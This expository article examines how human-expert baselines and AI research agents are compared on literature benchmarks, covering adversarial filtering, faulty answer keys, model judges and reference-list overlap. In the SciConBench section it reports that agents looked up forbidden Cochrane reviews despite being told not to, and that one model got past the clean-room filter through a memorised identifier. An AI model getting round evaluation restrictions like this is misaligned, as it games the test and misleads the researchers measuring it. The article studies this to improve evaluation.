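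The human baseline barely changed between the two sets of questions, but the agents went from leading by 21 to 47 points to somewhere between 3 points behind and 12 points ahead. People also know things before they start searching, but a model may have read the exact page that contains the answer, and a rule about search tools won't stop it from using what it remembers.

### Experts who use AI

Many researchers now use AI to search for and read papers, so a baseline is less realistic if the experts aren't allowed to use it. But an expert would get different scores with no tools, with ordinary search tools and with an agent, and each score would measure something different.

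Testing experts without tools measures how much people trained in the field already know, which would probably be very little on questions like LitQA2's. EMBL AI Librarian includes an equivalent test of a model. On open-ended versions of the 91 multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% without any search tool and 70.3% with web search. On a literature task, comparing an agent that can search with a person who can't would therefore be close to meaningless.

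An expert with search engines, databases and journal access is the usual baseline for testing whether an agent could look things up in a researcher's place. The nine LitQA2 evaluators were meant to work this way. Keeping AI out of experts' searches is harder now than in 2024. Search engines often show an AI-written answer above the results, so asking people to avoid AI would no longer be enough.

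Testing experts who can use an agent measures what the two can achieve together. PaperArena's candidates had some AI help, but from a chatbot rather than an agent. Suppose an expert scores 60% alone, an agent scores 70%, and the expert working with that agent scores 80%. The agent is then 10 points ahead of the expert alone and 10 points behind the pair. A headline could truthfully say that AI beats experts or that experts beat AI, depending on whether the study's experts worked alone or with the agent.

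The combined score may also mostly reflect the AI's answers. In ChatBench's pilots, participants who were wrong alone were right after using the chatbot in 66 cases, and in 63 of those the new answer was the one the chatbot had given. The participants weren't experts, who might have been better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. But when people improve by adopting a model's answers, the baseline rises with each new model, even if the people stay the same.

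People and agents can also do better together than separately by dividing the work. PaperQA2 declined about 22 of every 100 questions. If an expert answered only those and got half of them right, the pair would have 77 right answers, compared with 66 for the agent alone and 68 for the evaluators alone, and the expert would have far fewer questions to research. Half is a guess, since the questions an agent declines may be harder than average. Scoring agents and experts separately does not measure this benefit.

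Evidence about experts using research agents is still limited. In *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026), four experts with experience in language processing and four undergraduates used a fixed set of papers to predict how well AI models would generate code. Each participant answered five questions with general chatbots and five with a specialised agent. The experts took about as long per question with chatbots (10.7 minutes) as with the agent (10.3 minutes), while the undergraduates took 5.9 minutes with chatbots and 13.7 with the agent.

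Both groups rated their predictions as better justified when they used the agent, and five of the seven people who answered a final survey thought it had made them more accurate. These opinions don't measure actual accuracy. Everyone had AI in both conditions, so the study can't show how either group would have done with ordinary search tools.

### When an old human score meets a new agent

Testing people is slow and expensive, so researchers often reuse an earlier human score. Comparisons with that score can become less reliable over time.

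In July 2026, EMBL AI Librarian reused the human scores from LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks that includes LitQA2. It compared them with GPT-5.4's scores on four groups of LAB-Bench tasks. These involve looking things up in databases, troubleshooting protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning experiments, so they are mostly not literature tasks. The human experts averaged 73.2%, and GPT-5.4 with the new search tool averaged 54.6%. The paper calls the human scores a "reference ceiling".

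The two averages cover different questions. The human scores are for all of LAB-Bench, while the agent with the search tool answered only the public part, about 80% of it. Even if the agent had answered every missing question correctly, its average would have risen only to about 64%, still below the experts' average. The gap on individual tasks is less certain. On protocols, the experts led by 79.0% to 73.1%, but a perfect score on the missing fifth would have cut that lead to about half a percentage point.

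"Ceiling" is also a misleading word for a score that other models had already passed. Two months earlier, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reported that performance on the cloning tasks had risen above the human level, but cautioned that the human scores on those tasks had known weaknesses. The experts' 60% on cloning was the average for particular people under particular conditions, and a model or another group of people could do better.

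A human score borrowed from another study can also make agents look too good. Meta's report compares four models with LAB-Bench's human experts. The models did better only on LitQA2, and only when they could use tools. The tool was a version of PaperQA2 that Meta had loaded with every paper the LitQA2 questions were based on. The human evaluators in FutureHouse's study had to search the whole published literature for the right paper. Finding it in a small collection that is certain to contain it is much easier, so the models' higher scores aren't evidence that they search the literature better than experts.

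Laurent and colleagues designed LABBench2 as a harder successor, with more than 1,900 tasks, partly because models had come close to the top scores on parts of the original. People who had, or were studying for, a PhD in biology or a related subject wrote and reviewed most of the literature questions. The reviewers checked that each answer was correct and appeared in the source. But the paper reports no human baseline, so it doesn't show how often an expert who starts with only the question would find the answer.

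Models already do well on some of the new literature tasks. *BioMedArena* (2026) reports average scores between 75% and 93% for six models with a basic setup on questions about research papers, patents and clinical trials. These scores don't show that agents are now well ahead of experts, who scored 67.7% on LitQA2. Most of the questions about research papers are new, and nobody knows how the nine evaluators would have scored on them. None of them is multiple choice, so people can no longer guess from a list or rule out options.

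The same problem affects the tasks that models find hard. Laurent and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 26 to 46 points when models moved from LAB-Bench to the matching tasks in LABBench2. A model might score 75% on the old version of a task, where experts score 70%, and only 45% on the new one. If experts would score 60% on the new version, they would be 15 points ahead of the model, but if they would score 30%, the model's lead would have grown from 5 points to 15. Only testing people on the new questions could show which is the case.

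## Choosing the questions and setting the answer key

Before anyone takes the test, the people who build a benchmark decide which questions to keep and which answers to count as correct. Either decision can create or remove a gap between the scores of human experts and AI agents.

### How a filter can create a gap

A test on which every model scores 95% is little use for telling models apart, so benchmark builders look for questions that current models get wrong. A common way to find them is adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that existing models fail:

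1. Experts or models write a large pool of questions with answers.
2. The builders run one or more existing models on the pool.
3. They throw out the questions those models answer correctly.
4. They test people and models on the rest.

Suppose a model and a group of experts each get 70% of a pool of 1,000 questions right, and the experts' mistakes are independent of the model's. The 300 questions the model gets wrong become the benchmark. The model scores 0% on them, while the experts still get 210 right, or 70%. The benchmark shows a 70-point gap even though the two did equally well on the full pool.

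The filtering lowers the score of a newer model less if that model was not used in the filtering. If the newer model also answers 700 of the 1,000 questions correctly, including 120 of the 300 that the first model failed, it scores 40% on those 300.

| | Full pool of 1,000 | The 300 questions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model used in the filter | 70% | 0% |
| Newer model | 70% | 40% |
| Experts | 70% | 70% |

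The newer model is no better than the older one on the full pool, but anyone who sees only the benchmark will think models have improved by 40 points.

Real cases are usually less extreme. Questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, so the experts might get only half of the 300 right. The first model would also score a little above 0% on a second attempt, because some of its failures were bad luck.

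### Keeping the questions that experts get right

Selecting questions by whether experts agree on the answer raises the human score. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is an example, although answering them isn't a literature task. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that it was drawn from a larger set of 448. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65% of the larger set right, while skilled people from other fields got 34% after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with web access. Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

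The expert checkers score 100% on Diamond by definition, and the non-experts score below 50%. The gap is more than 50 points, compared with 31 on the larger set, even though the same people gave the same answers.

New experts would score less than 100%, but the selection would still raise their scores. Suppose any given expert has a 90% chance of getting each of 500 questions right and a 40% chance on each of another 500. Two experts would both be right on about 405 of the first group and 80 of the second. A third expert would score about 82% on those 485 questions, compared with 65% on the full pool. Diamond also leaves out the questions that most non-experts got right, which probably offsets some of this effect by removing easy questions. The experts' 65% on the larger set is therefore not a safe baseline for a model's score on Diamond.

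Selecting questions this way still makes sense because if two experts independently reach the answer in the key, the key is probably right.

### How three benchmarks chose their questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used adversarial filtering to build *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of subjects. They tested each question on leading models before accepting it and rejected those the models answered correctly. Reviewers with graduate training then checked the rest. The questions are meant to be hard to answer with a quick internet search, so the exam mostly tests knowledge and reasoning rather than work with the research literature.

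Phan and colleagues took the models' low scores as evidence of a large gap between models and human experts. But a question only got into the exam if models failed it, so low scores from those models, or similar ones, are weak evidence of a gap. Showing one would require experts to take the same exam. Scores have since risen a lot. Much of that is real progress, but newer models also have the advantage that they weren't used to filter the questions.

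LitQA2, the set of biology questions FutureHouse used to compare PaperQA2 with nine evaluators, had a lighter filter. Skarlinski and colleagues wanted each answer to appear in only one paper so they could check whether an agent had cited the right source, and they dropped questions that an AI system or a person could answer from a different paper. They also tried some draft questions on ChatGPT to catch easy ones and to get ideas for plausible wrong options. The ChatGPT check probably removed questions that a model could answer from memory, which would lower the scores of models without search more than those of an agent like PaperQA2.

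The one-paper rule also means that LitQA2 questions don't require weighing up papers that disagree. A good score is therefore evidence that a person or agent can find a fact, but not that they can judge a body of research.

For PaperArena, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 2,875 draft questions, which experts cut to 784. Wang and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on those questions, which could have given these two models an advantage. If Gemini misread a chart while drafting a question and the experts missed the mistake, it could be marked correct for misreading the chart the same way in the test. Gemini came first, but it may have been the best model anyway.

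Wang and colleagues don't describe rejecting any draft questions because a model had answered them correctly, so adversarial filtering is unlikely to explain PaperArena's 45-point gap. The experts had to trace every answer to evidence in the paper, which would have removed questions people couldn't answer and may have raised the human score a little.

### What a wrong key does to the scores

If 10 of the 100 answers in a key are wrong, a person who answers every question correctly will score 90%. Someone who is right 80% of the time will score about 72% (0.8 × 0.9), plus an occasional mark for making the same mistake as the key. The measured gap between them is therefore about 18 points instead of 20.

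If the answer key to a 100-question test has 10 wrong answers, anyone who scores above 90% must have given some of those wrong answers. An agent might do this if the model it runs on helped to write the key. If it gets 85 of the other 90 questions right and repeats 8 of the key's 10 mistakes, it will score 93%, while someone who answers every question correctly will score 90%.

Adversarial filtering increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because the filter model fails these questions as well as hard ones. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have wrong keys, and the filter model knows the true answer to 70% of the questions. It will fail 285 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty questions then rises from 5% in the pool to about 15% in the benchmark (50 of 335). A stronger filter model raises the share further, to about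 34% (50 of 145) if it knows the true answer 90% of the time.

Phan and colleagues estimate that expert reviewers disagree with the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam on 15.4% of the questions, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. In those three subjects, the figure is 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count an answer as disputed.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. A revision could fix a question's wording, its answer or its worked solution, so not every revised question necessarily had a wrong answer. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong.

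Zhai and colleagues had experts check the questions. They also had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for strong disagreement with the key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a simpler version of this check for statistics exams. The researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly, and found that the key was wrong for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam.

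Checking the answer key where models disagree with it takes little effort and clearly works, but it mainly finds mistakes in the key that reduce models' scores. If a model makes the same mistake as the key, the check doesn't flag the question and the model keeps its mark. Models' corrected scores can therefore be slightly too high, and a person who answered such a question correctly would still lose a mark.

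### Testing the experts behind the key

It is hard to tell how often experts make mistakes when they write an answer key, because there is usually nothing better to check their answers against. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) solved this by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they gave experts to check.

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, all with first-author papers in their area. Each wrote six research questions, which AI research systems answered with long reports. Each expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies there were only five experts.

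The experts checked about 40 sentences per report against the wider literature, marking each as supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Of the 621 sentences, 143 had known answers. Huang and colleagues had planted an error in 120 of these, for example by reversing cause and effect or overstating a finding. The other 23 were narrow claims that the team had checked against the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay, about $30 an hour on average, depended on passing them.

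On their own, the experts judged 87 of the 143 hidden sentences correctly, or 60.8%. Someone who marked every one as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 120 contained errors. Apart from the planted errors, only 27% of the sentences in the reports were unsupported, so the experts had good reason to expect most sentences to be true.

This unusual mix makes the 60.8% easy to misread. The experts made 56 mistakes, at most 23 of them on true sentences, so they missed between 33 (28%) and 56 (47%) of the 120 planted errors. If they missed 47% of errors but made no mistakes on true sentences, they would be right about 87% of the time on a normal mix of true and false sentences. The study is good evidence that experts overlook many errors in their own field, but it doesn't show that 40% of a typical expert-written key is wrong.

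Huang and colleagues then let agents challenge the experts' answers. An agent checked the same sentences and had to give evidence wherever it disagreed with the key. The researchers scored the agent only after the expert had decided whether to change the key. They did this three times with progressively stronger agents, two of which were versions of their own fact-checker, DeepFact-Eval.

| Round | Agent challenging the key | Hidden sentences right | Sentences experts worked on |
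|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 87 of 143 (60.8%) | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 115 of 143 (80.4%) | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 122 of 143 (85.3%) | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 130 of 143 (90.9%) | 182 |

The three later rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time.

In the first round of challenges, the agent was right on 104 of the hidden sentences (73%), and the experts and the agent together did better than either had alone. The experts changed their answers on 32 of the 40 sentences that only the agent had right, but kept their answers on 19 of the 23 that only they had right, so they weren't simply copying the agent. Both were wrong on another 16 sentences, and none of those were corrected.

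Some of the improvement may have had little to do with the agents' evidence. Learning that a sentence is in dispute is a useful hint, and a second look at it also helps. Huang and colleagues had no group of experts who rechecked their answers without an agent, so the study can't separate these effects.

The revised key may also favour the agents that helped revise it. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 scored 83.4% against the final key, while the best competing system, which had no chance to challenge the key, scored 69.1%. Huang and colleagues recognise that a key can drift towards its challengers' way of reasoning, and plan to have experts recheck it whenever updates change more than 5% of the verdicts.

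A similar problem arises when researchers review only an agent's disputed answers. On SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, DeepFact-Eval's score rose from 84.6% to an estimated 94.7% after Huang and colleagues examined the cases where it disagreed with the answer key. The score could only go up, because they didn't check the cases where the agent and the key agreed. If researchers recheck an agent's disputed answers but not an expert's, the comparison will favour the agent.

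### When an agent can look up the key

An agent with web search may find the benchmark's questions and answers online, as some of the people tested on LitQA2 did. It may also find the document that the answer key came from. This is a particular risk for benchmarks built from published reviews, where the answer is a paragraph the agent could copy.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* introduced SciConBench, a set of more than 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews, a widely trusted series of systematic reviews of medical evidence. A model turns each review's stated objective into a question, and the conclusion the review's authors wrote is the answer key. The agent has to search for evidence and write its own conclusion in one paragraph.

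Telling agents not to use Cochrane reviews didn't work, because they looked them up anyway. The researchers therefore built what they call a clean room, a filter between the agent and the web. It removes search results that:

- come from Cochrane's websites,
- have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or
- appeared after the review was published.

The filter also blocks web pages that mention Cochrane or the review's title. When the researchers checked 150 search results and pages by hand, the filter had caught about 97% of the leaks, and about 93% of what it blocked was a real leak. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still got past it by using a memorised review identifier to fetch the article from a database, so the researchers blocked that route too.

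To score a conclusion, a model splits it into single facts, and a model judge compares each fact with the review. The score has two parts:

factual precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

factual recall = share of the key's facts that the conclusion covers

Factual F1 combines factual precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose a conclusion contains 30 facts, of which the review supports 15 and contradicts 3. Its precision is the share supported (0.5) times the share not contradicted (0.9), or 0.45. If it covers 4 of the 10 facts in the key, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is about 0.42.

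The main test used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The table shows the average F1 for five of the systems.

| System | No search | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | not tested | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

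Every system did worse in the clean room, and the best agent lost a third of its score. Web search raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.091, but 0.085 of that gain disappeared in the clean room. Most of the apparent benefit of searching had come from finding the review itself. GPT-5.1 without search scored about the same as the best agent in the clean room.

The clean room may also have kept some legitimate evidence from the agents, since a medical paper can mention Cochrane without revealing the answer. The hand check suggests that this was a small part of the effect.

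The judge compared each of the agent's statements with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, and would count a true statement as unsupported if it appeared in neither. An F1 of 0.337 therefore doesn't mean that a third of the agent's statements were true. Submitting the review's own conclusions scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring method itself lowers the score only slightly when the wording is the same. For a fair comparison with agents, a second team of experts would have to work in the same clean room.

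Newer models do somewhat better. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room on 185 newer reviews, and six other new models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Kimi K3, which the researchers ran on both sets of reviews, scored 0.308 on the older ones and 0.323 on the newer ones, so the two sets seem about equally hard. Princeton University's *SciConBench* (2026), the benchmark's website, now adds reviews every month so that the benchmark includes some newer than the models' training data. It also tests each new model on a fixed core set, which makes it easier to tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the questions.

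### Can a model judge mark long answers?

In the main SciConBench test, the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, checked about 139,000 statements against the reviews, taking about two seconds for each. Doctors took around six minutes per statement, so one doctor working full-time would have needed about seven years to check them all.

Researchers usually test a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human experts, and use Cohen's kappa to correct for chance agreement. For SciConBench, two doctors first decided whether conclusions covered each of 119 facts from the keys. They agreed on 83.2% of the facts and would have agreed on about 51% by chance, so their kappa was (0.832 − 0.509) / (1 − 0.509), or 0.66. The table compares the doctors with each other and with the judge.

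| Question | Two doctors | Judge and each doctor, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Does the review support this statement? | 69.1% (κ = 0.52) | 69.5% (κ = 0.51) |
| Does the conclusion cover this fact? | 83.2% (κ = 0.66) | 85.4% (κ = 0.70) |

The judge agreed with the doctors about as often as the doctors agreed with each other. But the doctors disagreed on nearly a third of the statements in the first task, so this is a weak test of the judge. PaperArena's judge, which gave each answer a single mark, reached a kappa of 0.97 on questions that often had short answers.

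A third doctor settled the disagreements, and the judge matched the settled answers 83% of the time on the first task and 90% on the second. These figures are probably a little high because the researchers tried three models with many settings, then chose the one that did best on the same statements.

Long answers take more judgment to mark than short ones, which usually require comparing only one number or name with the key. If a review finds that a drug "may slightly reduce pain", markers might disagree about whether to accept "the drug reduces pain". Long answers also contain more facts that a marker could mislabel. In the clean room, o3-deep-research's conclusions contained about 30 facts each on average, so a judge that is right 83% of the time would mislabel about 5 of them.

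These errors don't cancel out over many answers. Suppose a judge gets 17% of supported statements wrong and 17% of unsupported ones. If 90% of an expert's statements and 45% of an agent's are supported, the judge will mark about 76% and 47% as supported. The measured gap is then about 30 points instead of 45. In general, an error rate of e in both directions multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e, so PaperArena's error rate of about 2% would hardly change it.

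If the judge makes more mistakes on one side's answers than on the other's, the measured gap could be too large or too small. Finding out requires checking the judge on both. Wang and colleagues did this for PaperArena, and the judge agreed with human markers almost equally often on Gemini's answers and the candidates'. The doctors who checked SciConBench's judge marked only conclusions written by models, so the only evidence of how well it marks conclusions written by people comes from the test with the reviews' own conclusions.

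## Comparing literature searches with an expert's list of papers

Marking a list of papers seems to need less judgement than marking a written conclusion. Researchers take an existing expert list, such as the references of a published review, give an agent the same topic and count how many of the listed papers it finds. *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI search tools, describes a 2024 study in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard tried to reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews on a shoulder problem.

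The expert's list is the answer key, so recall is the share of its papers that the agent found, and search precision is the share of the agent's papers that are on it. A third measure, overlap, counts both kinds of mistake:

overlap = shared papers / all the different papers on either list

Suppose an expert lists 30 papers, an agent lists 50, and 15 papers are on both lists. Recall is 15/30, or 50%, and search precision is 15/50, or 30%. The two lists contain 65 different papers (30 + 50 − 15), so the overlap is 15/65, or 23%.

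Overlap scores look low even when two lists are quite similar. Two lists of 30 papers that share 20 have an overlap of only 50%. A difference in length also limits the score. If the agent in the example had found all 30 of the expert's papers, the overlap would still have been only 60% because of its 20 extra papers.

### A search with a clear rule

The Spanish plume is a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. In 2025, the meteorologist David Schultz and two colleagues published a review of the 102 peer-reviewed articles they had found by searching for that exact phrase. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase, without giving them the review. Three were chat assistants in their research modes. The other two, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's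 Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer and can use its web browser.

| Tool | Model | Articles found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude (web) | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | | 57 | 56% |

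Gemini's score may be too low, because it reported 35 articles but named only 16. The other four tools reported no articles from outside the list, so their search precision was 100% and their only mistakes were missed articles. Some of these omissions were serious, because only 18 of the 102 articles discuss the Spanish plume in any depth, and the tools found between 4 and 12 of them.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then reran the two coding agents with a university library login. Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Each tool had only one run per condition, but luck is unlikely to explain such large increases. The login gave the agents access to paywalled articles and to some websites that had blocked them.

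The study has no human baseline. Schultz and his co-authors would score 100% because their own search produced the answer key. Another person's score would depend heavily on where they looked. Google Scholar, which searches the full text of articles, returned 183 results for the phrase, while Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11. A person who used only Web of Science could have found at most 11 of the 102 articles, about a quarter of what Codex found without the library login.

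### When experts choose the papers that matter

Most literature searches involve taste as well as matters of fact, such as whether an article contains the words "Spanish plume". In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) had eight experts each search the literature for a research project of their own. The experts were graduate students or postdocs who worked on the topic, and each chose up to 50 of the most important papers for their project. Three AI systems from mid-2025 searched for papers for the same projects, with the same limit, using a short description of each project's background and goal.

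The experts listed 194 papers, or about 24 per project. They then marked the irrelevant papers in the AI systems' lists.

| System | Papers listed | Also on the experts' lists | Recall | Overlap | Relevant, according to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 219 | 17 | 9% | 4.3% | 135 (62%) |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 157 | 18 | 9% | 5.4% | 137 (87%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 325 | 11 | 6% | 2.2% | 168 (52%) |

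Of the 157 papers that ChatGPT Deep Research returned, 18 were on the experts' lists, which is a precision of 11%. When the same experts were shown the papers and judged their relevance, its precision was 87%. That figure may be too high, because any paper that an expert didn't mark as irrelevant counted as relevant. Even so, irrelevant papers explain very little of the system's low overlap with the experts' lists.

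The low recall is harder to dismiss, because ChatGPT Deep Research missed 176 of the 194 papers that the experts had thought most important, even though it listed only about 20 papers per project and could have listed 30 more. Hell and colleagues noticed that the AI systems stayed close to the keywords in the project descriptions, while the experts also chose foundational papers and work from neighbouring fields. Someone who relied on the AI list alone would have got reasonable papers on the topic but missed most of the ones the expert wanted to build on.

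The matching rule was also strict. Experts and AI systems sorted their papers into four categories, such as "review" and "recent", and a paper counted as shared only if both put it in the same category. This probably made little difference, because 655 AI references were missing from the experts' lists under that rule, and 641 were still missing in a later check that ignored the categories.

In the same check, 22 of the 641 references were to papers that don't exist, and another 408 had at least one wrong detail, most often the first author. None of ChatGPT Deep Research's references were to nonexistent papers, and 78% were correct in every detail.

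In July 2026, Hell and colleagues repeated one of the eight projects with a newer model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5. It made no errors in the 40 references they checked, but its choice of papers was no closer to the expert's than ChatGPT-4o's had been. Each model found 4 of the 14 papers on the expert's list. The overlap was 7% for the new model and 9% for ChatGPT-4o, which had listed fewer papers.

### How far would two experts overlap?

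Hell and colleagues concluded from the low overlap that AI models don't yet reproduce a competent expert's search. But another competent expert might not reproduce it either. Only one expert searched the literature for each project, so we can't tell from the study how much two experts' lists would overlap.

A rough calculation shows how low the figure could be. If 200 papers are relevant to a project and two experts each pick 24 at random, they would share about 3 papers on average (24 × 24 / 200), an overlap of about 6%. If only 60 papers were relevant, they would share about 10, an overlap of about 25%.

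Experts don't choose papers at random, and they would probably agree most on famous ones. The overlap in the comparison with ChatGPT Deep Research fits this pattern, at 14% for highly cited papers and 4% for recent ones. Two experts' lists would therefore probably overlap by more than the random figure, but it is hard to say by how much.

In the repeated project, the AI systems' lists didn't match each other well either. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 listed 74 different papers between them and shared only 7, or 9%. Their lists overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the expert's. But in the Spanish plume search, Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research found 42 and 40 articles out of a combined total of no more than 57, so they must have shared at least 25, or 44%. Using the same model probably increased their overlap, though they were also following a rule that left little room for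 judgment.

The closest evidence about people comes from *CiteME* (2024), which tested the much narrower task of finding the one paper cited in an excerpt from a machine learning paper. People found it 69.7% of the time, in an average of 38 seconds, and the best agent found it 35.3% of the time.

*CiteGuard* (2025) later used the same excerpts to test whether an agent could suggest a suitable alternative to the cited paper. At least two annotators with a background in computer science judged whether each set of suggestions supported the claim as well as the original did, and they agreed 72.7% of the time.

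These figures are for one citation at a time. If two experts made lists of equal length and 70% of the papers on each were also on the other, the overlap would be 54%. Two experts' reading lists would probably overlap by less than that, because building a whole list involves many more choices than finding one cited paper. An agent's overlap of 5% could still be well below the human level, but it should be compared with a figure somewhere under 54%, not with 100%.

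### Papers that people cite for other reasons

The reference list of an ordinary research paper is a weaker answer key than that of a review, because authors also cite papers for reasons other than topic. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (Sahu, Charlin and Pal, 2026) tested AI search systems on the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. An AI judge rated 51% of the references as at least moderately relevant to the paper that cited them, compared with 86% and 88% of the papers in lists of the same length from the two best AI systems.

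This doesn't show that the AI systems chose better references. The judge compared the full text of the citing paper with the title and abstract of each cited one, and rated how relevant the topic was, not whether there was another good reason to cite it. Many papers cite the paper that introduced Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, because their experiments used it. That paper's abstract has nothing to do with most of their topics, so the judge would give it a low rating. The AI systems ranked papers using the same information, so they were selecting for much the same thing as the judge. Sahu and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against human ratings.

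Authors might also favour people they know. About 5.1% of the human references were to work by the authors themselves or their direct collaborators, compared with about 2% for the best AI systems. This difference of about 3 percentage points can explain only a small part of the gap of about 35 points in relevance.

The study also shows that recall means little unless you know the length of the list. The best system's recall was 22% when it returned 100 papers, 52% when it returned 1,000, and above 80% only when it returned around 10,000. The papers in the test had about 37 references each, so a list of 10,000 would contain roughly 30 of the cited papers and 9,970 others.

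### AutoResearchBench and the 9% scores

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems by asking for papers that meet stated conditions. *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 problems of this kind about computer science papers. The best scores were just over 9%. No group of people took the test, so these scores don't show whether experts would do better, although experts' results in other studies were much higher.

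In 400 of the problems, the agent has to find every paper that meets several conditions. In one problem, it must find studies from 2022 to 2025 that applied language models to socially sensitive tasks, such as fair hiring or spotting misinformation. The studies must have adapted the models only slightly and compared them with strong alternatives of another type. The average problem has about nine correct papers.

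The best model on these problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average overlap of 9.31% with the key. Its recall was 18% and its search precision 17%, so it typically found one or two of the nine papers and submitted several wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher recall, at 34%, but only 6% of the papers it submitted were correct, and its overlap was lower.

These low scores are better evidence of real mistakes than the scores in the physics study. Experts checked a sample of the submitted papers that weren't in the key, and 96% of those papers broke at least one of the conditions. In the physics study, the experts accepted 119 of the 139 extra papers from ChatGPT Deep Research, or 86%.

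However, AutoResearchBench's answer key may favor the models that helped make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 voted on which additional papers met the conditions, before people audited the results. Gemini and GPT-5.4 then took the top two places, although Sonnet came only ninth.

In the other 600 problems, the agent must identify a single paper from indirect clues. For example, one clue is that one of the paper's authors had earlier posted a preprint about predicting sequences of points along elongated shapes. In a tenth of the problems no paper fits, and the agent has to recognise this. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an accuracy of 9.39%.

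Adversarial filtering explains at least part of that low score. Xiong and colleagues dropped any problem that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash solved, or that a person solved within 10 minutes using the same search tool. In the main test, Sonnet got 7% of the remaining problems right and Flash got 3%, so both models solved some problems they had failed during filtering.

People would also score close to zero on these problems in 10 minutes, because of how Xiong and colleagues chose them. Nobody knows how people would do with an hour or a day. *SciExplore* has the same limitation, since it includes only questions that annotators had failed to solve in 10 minutes with a search engine.

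Filtering out problems that models can solve may also remove many that people find easy. CiteGuard sorted CiteME's 130 excerpts by how many of five models found the cited paper. People found it for 21 of the 22 excerpts that every model got right, but for only 5 of the 23 that every model got wrong. A human score on AutoResearchBench might therefore be far below the 70% that people reached on all of CiteME.

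OpenAI's Deep Research scored higher than Opus 4.6's 9%. Using its own search tools, it solved 11 of the 50 single-paper problems that Xiong and colleagues gave it, or 22%. With so few problems, the 95% interval is wide, from about 13% to 35%, but even the low end is above 9%. On the problems with several correct papers, Deep Research did worse than most of the other systems, with an overlap of 4%.

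More attempts also helped. The AutoResearchBench Team reports on the benchmark's website that Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 6% of the single-paper problems in one attempt and 24% in at least one of 16 attempts. A user would still have to work out which of the 16 answers was right. All of these models date from early 2026 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best agents perform in December 2026.

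### Screening papers and extracting data

After the search in a systematic review, reviewers screen the papers to decide which to include, then extract the data they need from those. Two people often do this work separately and compare their decisions to catch mistakes.

Al Kalbani and colleagues tested a similar step by giving the PDFs of all 102 Spanish plume articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. The tools had to record, among other things, whether each article discussed the Spanish plume in depth or only mentioned it in passing. In the published review, 18 articles were in-depth discussions and 84 were passing mentions.

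| | Codex | NotebookLM | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth articles recognised (of 18) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Passing mentions wrongly called in-depth (of 84) | 66 (79%) | 65 (77%) | 34 (40%) |
| Accuracy | 35% | 36% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

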